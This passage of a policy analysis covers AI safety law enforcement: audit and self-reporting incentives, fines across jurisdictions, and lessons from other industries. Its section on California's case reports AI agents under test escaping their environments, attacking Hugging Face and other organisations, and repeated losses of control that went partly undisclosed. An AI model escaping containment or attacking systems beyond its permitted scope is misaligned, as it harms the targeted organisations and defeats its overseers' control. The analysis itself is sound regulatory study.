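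Detection also depends on the timing of inspections. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) analyzes an inspector who has a limited number of visits over a given period and can catch a violation only while it is happening. Suppose the inspector has one visit in twelve months, and the company would lose three times as much if caught as it would gain if not. The inspector should visit in the first month with a probability of 1 in 15. If it has not yet visited, the probability should rise each month, reaching 1 in 5 in the eleventh. If the inspector commits to this schedule, the company obeys the law until the visit takes place, after which it can violate the law without being caught.

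An audit of records is less vulnerable to this, because a test skipped in March leaves a gap that an auditor can still find in December. Checking live conduct, such as who has access to model weights on a given day, is more like von Stengel's case.

Under continuous monitoring, a company reports figures every month and an auditor checks some of them, which gives the company more ways to avoid detection. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated companies that shade their reports under several kinds of audit policy. The two general ways these companies escaped detection were to report accurately only when they expected a check, and to supply so little evidence that the auditor could not tell a false figure from random variation.

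Each of these needs its own remedy. In the simulations, a company that knew the audit dates showed no discrepancies on those dates, so a policy of auditing more intensively after a suspicious result never took effect. Discrepancies appeared once the auditor picked the dates at random and kept them secret. Requiring a minimum amount of evidence dealt with the thin reports. Burnat and Davidson invented the figures to test audit policies and did not fit them to any real company, so their work shows how monitoring can fail but not how often it does.

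### When a company reports itself

Some violations are known only to the company that committed them, and the cheapest way to find out about those is to make confession worthwhile. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, give the condition. Let S be the penalty for a violation that the authority discovers by itself, T the penalty for one that the company reports, and p the detection probability. A risk-neutral company reports if

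T ≤ p × S

If a developer has a 25% chance of being caught and the fine is $2.04 billion, hiding a violation costs it $510 million on average. It will confess if the fine for a reported violation is no more than that, which requires a discount of at least 75%. If the chance of being caught is 10%, the discount has to be at least 90%.

A severe fine with no discount for self-reporting therefore discourages disclosure. If the chance of detection is 25%, a developer that reports itself and pays the full $2.04 billion is on average $1.53 billion worse off than if it had kept quiet. Doubling the fine doubles this difference to $3.06 billion, along with the amount the company would be willing to spend on concealment.

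Kaplow and Shavell showed that a discount of the right size for companies that report themselves doesn't weaken deterrence. If the reduced fine T equals p × S, the probability of being caught times the full fine, a company expects to pay the same as before and so breaks the rule just as often, but the authority no longer has to investigate the companies that confess. If an authority examines a random 25 of 100 companies, and 20 of the 100 have broken a rule, it finds about 5 violations. If those 20 companies report themselves, the authority learns of all 20 violations and needs only 20 examinations to cover a quarter of the other 80. Companies that dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known sum instead of risking a larger one.

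The discount for self-reporting can be too generous. If the developer that gains $500 million by skipping a test could confess and pay $100 million, it would skip the test, confess and keep $400 million. To deter the violation and still get a report when one happens, the reduced fine has to lie between the gain and the expected penalty for hiding. In the example, that range is only $500 million to $510 million. If the probability of detection is 10%, no reduced fine can do both, because hiding costs $204 million on average and any fine low enough to bring in a report is too low to remove the gain. Self-reporting therefore can't replace other ways of catching violations, because it works only when the company already has good reason to fear them.

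When a company confesses also matters. A developer that expects an audit next month is more likely to be caught than it was a few months earlier, and may come forward only because the discount for confessing is about to expire. A regulator can reserve the largest discounts for companies that report early.

A company that reports its own violation may lose customers and be sued by injured people, and a regulator can discount only the fine. California limits the loss of customers by exempting incident reports from its public-records law. A state that caps fines for first violations at $1 million can offer little besides this confidentiality, because a 75% discount on a $1 million fine won't persuade a company to report if it expects to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in business.

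### Who pays the auditor

The inspection game assumes that the auditor wants to find violations, which is doubtful when the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. If the auditor would lose next year's contract over a critical report, the reward r may be smaller than the cost k, or negative. The auditor then gains nothing by looking hard, and a company that cares only about money violates every time.

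Credit ratings are the best-known warning about letting companies pay for their own assessments. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that put together mortgage-backed securities paid agencies such as Moody's to rate them, and could switch to a rival if they expected a better rating there. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that Moody's had given its top rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. Of those given the top rating in 2006, 83% were later downgraded. The commission blamed several causes, including pressure from the paying clients, faulty models and too few staff. The agencies might have got many of these ratings wrong even if investors had been paying, so we can't tell from this episode how much of the damage the fees caused.

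In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit. In a field experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues changed this arrangement for a randomly selected group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of the readings taken again. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard, and the factories went on to pollute less. Because the researchers made these changes together, the effect of who paid can't be separated from the effect of the repeat readings.

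American accounting took a different approach. After the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies. It inspects audit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years. Companies still pay their own auditors, but an auditor that is lenient with a client now risks sanctions from the board.

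Some foreign governments kept the PCAOB's inspectors out, which let the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux compare auditors the board could inspect with those it could not. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, he found that auditors open to inspection more often warned that a client might not survive and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their earnings. Countries that admit foreign inspectors may differ in other ways from those that refuse, but the pattern is what one would expect if inspections deter auditors from overlooking problems.

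Staff at the accounting firm KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, and used them to improve the paperwork beforehand. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the SEC in 2019. Burnat and Davidson's point about private schedules evidently also applies to those who inspect auditors' work.

Illinois has banned the most blatant conflicts of interest, which are financial ties and fees that depend on the audit's result. But auditors still have an incentive to please developers so that they are hired again, and with so few large developers, losing one client may mean losing a good share of the market. Publishing audit reports helps somewhat, because an auditor would be embarrassed if it gave a clean report to a developer that later turned out to have ignored its framework. The draft legislation in Congress to license AI auditors could go further if the licensing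 body re-examined some audits and could withdraw licences.

### Employees

An engineer on a safety team can know, without sampling controls, that a test never took place. Whether they tell anyone depends on the risk to their career and what they stand to gain.

Under a law passed in 2010, the SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money collected when their original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million. By September 2024 it had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people, including $279 million to one whistleblower in 2023. Awards also attract unhelpful tips. The agency received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them.

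Some whistleblowers who receive large payouts would have come forward anyway, so the payouts don't prove that awards uncover more fraud. The best evidence in the study by Dyck, Morse and Zingales comes from health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers from companies that defrauded it. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care, compared with 14% in industries without such rewards. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the awards may not explain the whole difference.

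AI whistleblowers are protected from retaliation but get no comparable award. California forbids frontier developers to retaliate against certain employees who report a violation of its AI law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager with the power to investigate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their officers and directors on the reports at least quarterly. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who overhears that a test was faked has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of law-breaking.

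The EU's AI Office has opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and for complaints, including one for downstream providers, the companies that build their own products on a developer's model. These companies test the model through daily use and may be the first to notice that it doesn't behave as documented, but they also depend on the developer for access. Since August 2026, the EU's general whistleblower directive has protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act.

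Whistleblower awards on the SEC's scale, 10% to 30% of the fine, would compensate people much better under European fines than under American ones. A $2.04 billion European fine would produce an award of $204 million to $612 million, enough to compensate most people for the end of a career. A $1 million American fine would produce at most $300,000, less than many senior AI researchers earn in a year.

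## Fines in AI safety laws and the first cases

The two fines in the worked examples, $1 million and 3% of turnover, come from laws that also calculate fines differently. The European Union caps the total fine, while the American states fine developers for each violation. Several bills in Congress would fine them for each violation on every day it lasts. The same broken promise could therefore bring a developer very different fines in different places. The last two rows of the table are bills that Congress had not passed by early December 2026.

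| Law or bill | Largest fine | What it applies to | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer's infringement | European Commission |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million | Each violation | State attorney general |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | First violation, then each later one | State attorney general |
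| Illinois's SB 315 | $1 million | A first violation | State attorney general |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 30 million won (about $20,000) | Each violation | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 | Each violation, each day | Federal government |
| FRONTIER Act | $1 million | Each violation, each day | US attorney general and participating states |

### The European Union

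Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or €15 million if that is more, for intentionally or negligently breaching its duties. The same maximum applies to a developer that obstructs an investigation or fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for withholding information or access, but that limit comes from Article 99, which covers false information given to national authorities.

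The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the €15 million limit applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could be fined up to 30% of its turnover.

Article 101 requires the Commission to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement when it sets a fine, so a long breach should bring a larger fine than a short one. The article sets no fixed amount per violation or per day, so nobody can work out the fine in advance. The Commission must also take account of any commitments the developer has made, including those in the voluntary Code. It has not yet fined anyone under this article, so it is unclear how it would treat a developer that had broken several duties at once.

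In EU competition cases, the "preceding financial year" is the year before the decision, not the year before the violation. If the Commission reads the AI Act in the same way, a developer's growth during an investigation will raise the maximum fine and offset some or all of the effect of the delay.

A case can end without a fine. Christoph describes the Commission's powers as a sequence in which it can demand documents, then evaluate the model, and then require corrective measures or, at the extreme, the model's withdrawal. At the later stages, the Commission can open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments that would address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

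Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it the preliminary findings and hear its reply. The developer can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's procedure is easier than that of an American attorney general, who must first persuade a judge, but the Commission may not have the staff to use it often. Christoph calls the AI Office significantly underresourced and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

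### California

The penalty clause of SB 53 (California Legislature, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*) covers missing documents, prohibited false statements, unreported incidents and breaches of the developer's own framework. The fine depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million. Only the attorney general can sue, so a rival company, an injured person or a watchdog group can do no more than complain to that office.

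The clause applies only to large developers. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must also report critical safety incidents, but it faces no fine under this clause for failing to do so.

SB 53's penalty clause doesn't say how to count violations. Suppose a framework promises five tests before each release, and the developer skips all five for three models in a row. The attorney general could count one violation for the decision to stop testing, three for the releases or fifteen for the tests, so the maximum fine could be $1 million, $3 million or $15 million. The clause doesn't mention days either. A report published a year late may draw a larger fine than one published a week late, because the lapse is more severe, but the maximum for that violation is still $1 million.

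Legislators cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection two weeks before it became law. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, narrowed some of the reportable incidents to those that actually cause harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

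Dropping the audits and the contractors' protections probably mattered more than cutting the fine, because it lowered the chance that anyone would find a violation. To cancel the $500 million gain in the worked example, the state would have had to prove 50 violations at the old maximum fine or 500 at the new one, and neither is likely.

A low cap on fines may still be enough to enforce some of the law's duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Publishing a framework costs a large developer very little, so it gains little by refusing, and a refusal is almost certain to be detected because anyone can see whether the framework has been published. A $1 million fine can therefore plausibly make a developer publish. The same fine may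 not be enough to make a developer follow its framework when that means holding back a profitable model.

### New York and Illinois

New York's maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in June 2025 set maximums ten times as high, at $10 million and $30 million. The higher maximum for repeat violations gives a developer that has already been fined more reason to be careful, but it does little to deter the first violation.

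Illinois also caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, which could give a developer that expects a bad report a reason to refuse the audit the law requires. Suppose the developer has broken its framework in five ways that an auditor would find. Refusing the audit risks one such fine, while allowing it gives the state evidence of five violations. Refusing looks cheaper on the fines alone, though the attorney general would notice the missing report and want to know why. A much larger fine for refusing an audit than for an ordinary violation would remove this incentive.

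### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and has a maximum fine of 30 million won, or roughly $20,000. Anthropic takes in that much revenue in under ten seconds at its third-quarter rate.

The act requires developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks, but the ministry cannot fine them directly for failing to do so. It can fine a company for failing to tell users that they are dealing with generative AI, for failing to appoint a domestic representative when the law requires one, or for disobeying a corrective order. A developer that neglects its risk assessment can therefore be fined only after it disobeys an order to comply. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any fines. If the act changes what a large foreign developer does, it will be because of the orders and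 the publicity.

### Daily fines before Congress

*EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that US Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. The bill would create an AI safety board in the Commerce Department and require developers to share new models with the government before release. *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026) reports that the two senators and Andy Kim of New Jersey tried to force a vote on the bill. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

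The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, would set the maximum fine at $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the law alongside the U.S. Attorney General.

With a fixed fine, a developer gains from every month that its violation stays hidden, whereas a daily fine keeps growing. At $1 million a day, the maximum fine for a violation that the government discovers after two years is $730 million. A daily fine also gives the developer a reason to stop, while under SB 53 a developer that has already broken its framework may owe no more for continuing.

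These fines are still small compared with the $500 million gain in the worked example. A single violation would have to last 500 days at $1 million a day, or about five and a half years at $250,000 a day, for the maximum fine to match that gain. With a 25% chance of detection, it would have to last four times as long for the expected fine to match the gain. But maximum fines for ten simultaneous violations, at $1 million a day each, would reach $500 million in 50 days.

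A daily fine also requires someone to decide when a violation ends. If a developer releases a model without a promised test, the violation could end on the day of release, when the developer runs the test, or when it withdraws the model. Warner's other bill avoids this problem. Developers that failed to give the National Security Agency a new model's weights at least 21 days before introducing it would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model remained available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That comes to at least $36.5 million a year.

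A minimum fine is unusual, since most of these laws set only a maximum and let a court go as low as it likes. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill sponsored by Senator Josh Hawley, also sets a minimum, of $1 million per day. A minimum makes the fine more predictable for the developer and stops a cautious judge from reducing it to a token sum. But it would also apply to a company that had made a small, honest mistake.

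Developers have often asked for one federal law in place of many state laws, and some of these bills would provide one. Mills reports that the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a House discussion draft, would block state laws on AI development for three years. The draft largely keeps the states' definitions of a frontier model and a catastrophic risk, but has penalties of up to $1 million per day, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act would displace the California, New York and Illinois laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on an online forum, criticises it for leaving out the whistleblower protections in the earlier House draft. Employees could report an incident to the government under the FRONTIER Act, but the act would not stop their employer from dismissing them for it. If fewer employees report incidents as a result,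 larger fines might not raise the expected penalty.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, the safety framework that SB 53 requires. The company committed to assessing each new model for four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier would require particular safeguards.

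The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken this promise three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, and the safety reports for these models contained no tiers for any of the four risks.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to severe risks. It described the newer framework as an explanation of how its practices fit particular legal requirements. OpenAI had disclosed Astra's hacking abilities, which it put in the highest category of the Preparedness Framework. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, so OpenAI can't easily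 argue that it assessed that risk under the Preparedness Framework instead.

OpenAI published no tiers, and outsiders cannot tell whether it assigned any internally. If it didn't, it appears to have broken its own framework. If it did but kept them private, it may have followed the framework but fallen short of its separate duty to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. The attorney general could find out by asking for the records.

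The possible fine depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each of the three releases as one violation, the maximum would be $3 million. If it counted each release's four missing tiers separately, there would be twelve violations and a maximum of $12 million. New York's law, had it been in force, would have allowed up to $7 million for three violations and $34 million for twelve, because its higher rate would apply from the second violation onward.

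Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that under SB 53 "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". This is a strength of the law, since a company can hardly complain that its own rules are unreasonable, but it also encourages companies to write vague rules. OpenAI became open to this accusation because it had promised specific tiers. A developer that had promised only to "consider" loss of control would have been much harder to catch. OpenAI could even remove the tiers now if it published the changed framework and its reasons within 30 days.

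The FRONTIER Act would partly address this problem by requiring the very largest developers to hire government-licensed verifiers, who would judge whether the framework and the safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. A developer whose framework committed it to almost nothing would fail that assessment even if it had followed the framework fully.

### California's case against OpenAI

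In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing left their test environments. OpenAI's agents attacked systems at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's attacked systems at three other organisations.

SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI attack (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the law, a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and an attack on a company's servers ordinarily causes neither. The rule on models that deceive their developers might have fitted better, but the state would have had to prove a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the attack a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen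 SB 53 after the hack*).

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November without using SB 53's penalty clause. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two older laws. One forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, including misleading advertising. The other lets the state act against a public nuisance, which is something that harms or endangers the community at large.

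Bonta's case under the first law is largely about deception. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. Bonta alleges that it removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company failed to follow its own internal policies. This resembles a breach of SB 53's duty to follow a framework, but here Bonta uses it to show that OpenAI's public statements were misleading.

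This use of consumer law could make SB 53 stronger than its fines alone would. If a company never talks about safety, prosecutors have few statements to challenge as deceptive. SB 53 requires large developers to make statements about safety in their frameworks and model reports, and consumer law may let the state punish false ones without SB 53's $1 million limit.

The complaint also shows how much a regulator depends on what a company will tell it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI had disclosed 27 incidents but admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI had disclosed about a third at most. He accuses the company of answering his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and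 other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports the attorney general's claim that OpenAI did not cooperate. In the EU, withholding this information could by itself lead to a fine of 3% of turnover, whereas a California attorney general has to ask a court to enforce an unanswered subpoena.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, its stronger safeguards, and its contacts with the attorney general's office. At least one other developer, Anthropic, does have the same problem, but that does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people about how it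 handled the problem.

The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation, repayment to customers, surrender of profits, and orders that would change how OpenAI works. The $2,500 maximum is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, but the number of violations can be far larger. If each loss of control counted as one violation, 80 of them would cost at most $200,000. If each customer who saw a misleading statement counted as one violation, a million customers would raise the maximum to $2.5 billion.

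In 2022 a California appeals court accepted a count of more than 240,000 violations when it upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted individual marketing communications, such as brochures, under two consumer laws and set the penalty at $1,250 per violation. At the full $2,500, the state would need 200,000 violations to reach $500 million. OpenAI has far more users than that, but Bonta would have to prove how many of them its statements about testing were likely to mislead, and few subscribers read a safety framework before they sign up.

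Surrender of profits raises a different difficulty because OpenAI is running at a loss, so its lawyers may well argue that it has none to surrender. The state could reply that a company can lose money overall and still gain from a particular practice, such as releasing a product a month earlier because it spent less on containing its tests. To put a figure on that gain, a court would have to make the same calculation as the worked example, which used assumed numbers.

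The public nuisance claim has no fixed limit, because a court can order a company to pay for removing the danger. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies responsible for lead paint in older homes, and they settled two years later for $305 million. That paint was still on the walls, but the attack on Hugging Face is over. Bonta argues that the danger continues because OpenAI is still building and testing such models, which he says threatens any computer connected to the internet. One of the main disputes in the case will probably be whether a risk of future attacks is enough for a public nuisance.

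### The European Commission and the exemption for research

The European Commission can impose a larger fine but has moved more slowly. Its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, announced in October that the AI Office had begun to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by requesting information. The office asked about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments that the models can't break out of. Mills dates the first letters to 1 September and counts more than 30 recipients. Virkkunen said only that the requests went to the providers of the most advanced models around the world.

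OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reports that both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but that the AI Office judged the documents insufficient.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Among other things, it wanted to know whether the attacks had hit any EU-based organisations.

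The companies' most obvious defence is that Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development until a developer places the model on the market or puts it into service. Both companies' incidents happened during tests, and in October lawyers questioned whether the Act covers them. The exemption also serves a policy purpose, because developers need to find out what a dangerous model can do before deciding whether to release it, and they may test less if every failed experiment could lead to a fine.

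Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could get around this by treating the incidents as evidence that the companies had failed to assess risks properly during their internal research. Article 55 gives that argument some support, because it covers systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. If Article 2(8) excluded everything that happens before release, the word "development" in Article 55 would have little effect. A court could, however, reconcile the two articles by reading "development" as the further development of models already on the market.

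Whether the exemption applies may therefore depend largely on which models the companies were testing. Bonta describes the models in the Hugging Face attack as experimental versions, which favours OpenAI. If a model in any of the incidents was already on sale in Europe, its developer would find it much harder to invoke the exemption for that model.

Article 2(8) has its own exception for testing in real-world conditions, but that exception fits these cases poorly, even though an agent that attacks a real company is acting in the real world. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data on how a system performs its intended purpose, and neither company meant its tests to leave the simulation.

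OpenAI could also argue that the attack happened too early to be fined. It took place in July 2026, when the duties in Article 55 already applied, but the Commission's power to fine did not begin until 2 August. European law generally forbids a penalty that did not exist at the time of the offence. The Commission could reply that the offence was the weak risk assessment behind the attack, rather than the attack itself, and that the offence continued after 2 August. It would then need evidence of how OpenAI ran its tests in August and later, which its requests for information are meant to produce. A misleading answer to those requests would be a separate ground for a fine, although a developer could still argue that the Commission had no right to ask about exempt research.

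## How polluters, banks and online platforms responded to fines

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer had paid a fine under an AI safety law, so evidence on whether fines change conduct has to come from older industries. The clearest evidence comes from American paper mills, which had to report their water pollution every month whether or not anyone inspected them. Researchers could therefore count violations that regulators had not punished.

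### Paper mills

In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied 217 large mills in 23 regulatory jurisdictions, using records from 1988 to 1996. The mills broke their limits on suspended solids or oxygen-consuming waste 423 times. The authorities issued 24 fines averaging $48,000, about one for every 18 violations, and 44 formal orders and notices without fines. They inspected each mill about once a year.

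Shimshack and Ward tested whether violations became rarer than usual in the year after a fine, adjusting for the season, the local economy and lasting differences between mills and between states. A simple comparison of fined mills with other mills would be misleading because regulators focus on the mills that pollute most. In the paper's uncorrected figures, mills with more inspections have more violations. The study measured separately whether the authority had recently fined a particular mill and whether it had fined any mill in its jurisdiction, which let the researchers distinguish a change at the fined mill from a change at all mills in the jurisdiction.

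One additional fine cut violations across the whole jurisdiction by about two-thirds in the following year. The response shared by all mills reduced violations by 64%. Adding the fined mill's own extra response raised the reduction to 67%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Simply comparing years after a fine with other years gives a similar reduction of 62%. In the second year, the shared response reduced violations by about 27%. Orders and notices without a fine had no detectable effect.

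When one mill paid a $48,000 fine, its neighbours had reason to clean up because they could now see a higher chance of being punished themselves. The mills reported their own violations, so they knew the regulator could see them, but they did not know whether it would act. Since it usually did nothing, even a single fine gave them new information. Mills could also avoid many violations cheaply, by maintaining their equipment or being more careful.

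A first European fine on an AI developer could have the same effect on the others. Suppose the developer in the worked example thinks it has a 10% chance of being fined, then raises that estimate to 25% after a rival is fined. The expected cost of a 3% fine rises from $204 million to $510 million, just above the $500 million it would gain by skipping the test. If fines were capped at $1 million, the rival's fine would make almost no difference.

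This evidence is limited because only eight authorities issued the 24 fines, and an authority that starts fining mills may also have become stricter in ways the records don't capture. Some mills might have responded by falsifying their reports, but Shimshack and Ward checked for this and found that mills did not report significantly more pollution when an inspector was present. The biggest difference from AI is that the mills measured known pollutants at a known pipe every month, while no AI developer reports each month how many safety tests it skipped.

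### Banks and repeat offending

Financial firms worldwide were fined about $400 billion between 2008 and 2020, according to *Law enforcement spillover effects in the financial sector* (Agarwal and Muckley, 2022). If large fines were enough to make firms obey the law, banks should by now be unusually law-abiding.

Governments do not measure corporate crime as they measure burglary, so nobody can check this directly. In a 2021 article, "Corporate Crime and Punishment", the law professors Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin used three indirect measures: reports of suspicious activity that financial firms file with the US Treasury, consumers' complaints about financial companies, and whistleblowers' tips to the SEC. All three had risen over the previous decade, though some of the rise may only mean that complaining had become easier. Lund and Sarin also found that repeat offending by public companies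 was increasing. Repeat offenders were much larger than other offenders but paid smaller fines relative to their revenue and market value. In terms of the compliance condition, the fines did not keep up with what a large company could gain.

Many of the biggest bank cases ended in a deferred prosecution agreement, in which prosecutors file criminal charges and promise to drop them after a few years if the company pays a penalty, improves its controls and commits no new crimes. Until then, the company could still be convicted, which in theory gives it more reason to reform than a fine it has already paid. Under a non-prosecution agreement, which is milder, prosecutors don't file charges.

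The law professor Brandon Garrett assembled the main database of both kinds. In his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014), he examined 255 agreements that American prosecutors made with companies between 2001 and 2012. Only about a quarter required an independent monitor to check the company's reforms. Even then, outsiders often can't tell whether the reforms worked, because the monitors' reports are usually secret. In 2017 an appeals court blocked the release of the monitor's report on HSBC, a British bank. The Illinois AI law is better in this respect because it makes developers publish a redacted copy of each audit.

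HSBC's case also shows how hard it is to count repeat offenders. In December 2012 the bank agreed to pay $1.9 billion, about five weeks of its pre-tax profit, for letting drug cartels launder money through its accounts and for violating American sanctions. Prosecutors dropped the charges five years later. The next month, HSBC signed a second agreement, over currency traders who had profited from clients' confidential orders in 2010 and 2011. Those trades took place before the first agreement, so they aren't evidence that it failed.

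The case of UBS, a Swiss bank, is a clearer example of failure. In December 2012 it signed a non-prosecution agreement over its manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. According to the US Justice Department, it continued to deceive currency-trading clients after signing. In 2015 the department declared that UBS had breached the agreement, and UBS pleaded guilty over LIBOR and paid a further $203 million.

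Lisa Monaco, then the US deputy attorney general, said in 2021 that between 10% and 20% of significant corporate criminal settlements involved a company that had settled with the Justice Department before. Some of these repeat settlements, like HSBC's, will concern old conduct that came to light late. A bank with 200,000 employees will also accumulate more violations than a small one that is just as careful. Even so, the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that one settlement reforms a company.

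Boeing's agreement is closer to the AI laws, because it depended on a company's promise to improve its own controls. Prosecutors had charged Boeing with deceiving the regulators who assessed the 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Under a 2021 agreement, Boeing paid $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, and promised a programme to prevent further fraud. In 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken that promise. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal, and in 2025 the department accepted another agreement without a conviction. An AI developer might reasonably doubt that it would face anything worse than a new settlement if it broke its promises too.

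Evidence of spillovers between financial firms comes mainly from share prices. Agarwal and Muckley began with 171 British enforcement actions from 2009 to 2019. They removed actions against individuals, cases already in the news, and cases in which other company news could have moved the price, which left 69. British regulators generally announce a case only once they have established misconduct, so investors learn most of it at once. Over the three days around an announcement, shares in similar firms fell by 0.48% more than the market's movement predicted. (The fined firms lost about eight times the amount of the fine.)

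Investors apparently concluded that similar firms were now more likely to be fined, or would have to spend more to avoid fines. Agarwal and Muckley also describe a study of the LIBOR scandal in which shares fell at firms with similar opportunities to rig the rate, but not at others. These results are consistent with the findings on paper mills, but they show only what investors expected, not whether the firms' managers drew the same conclusion and tightened their controls.

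### Facebook's $5 billion penalty

In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook. The company had agreed in a 2012 order not to mislead users about how much control they had over their data, and the FTC charged it with breaking that order. The state AI laws similarly punish a developer for breaking its own published commitments.

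The penalty was about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, three times the 3% maximum that the EU's AI Act sets for developers of general-purpose models. Yet Facebook's share price rose by nearly 2% the day news of the settlement leaked, adding about $10 billion to the company's value. The price already reflected most of the penalty, because Facebook had warned investors in April to expect a bill of $3 billion to $5 billion. The leak also removed the risk of something worse, such as limits on how the company could use data for advertising.

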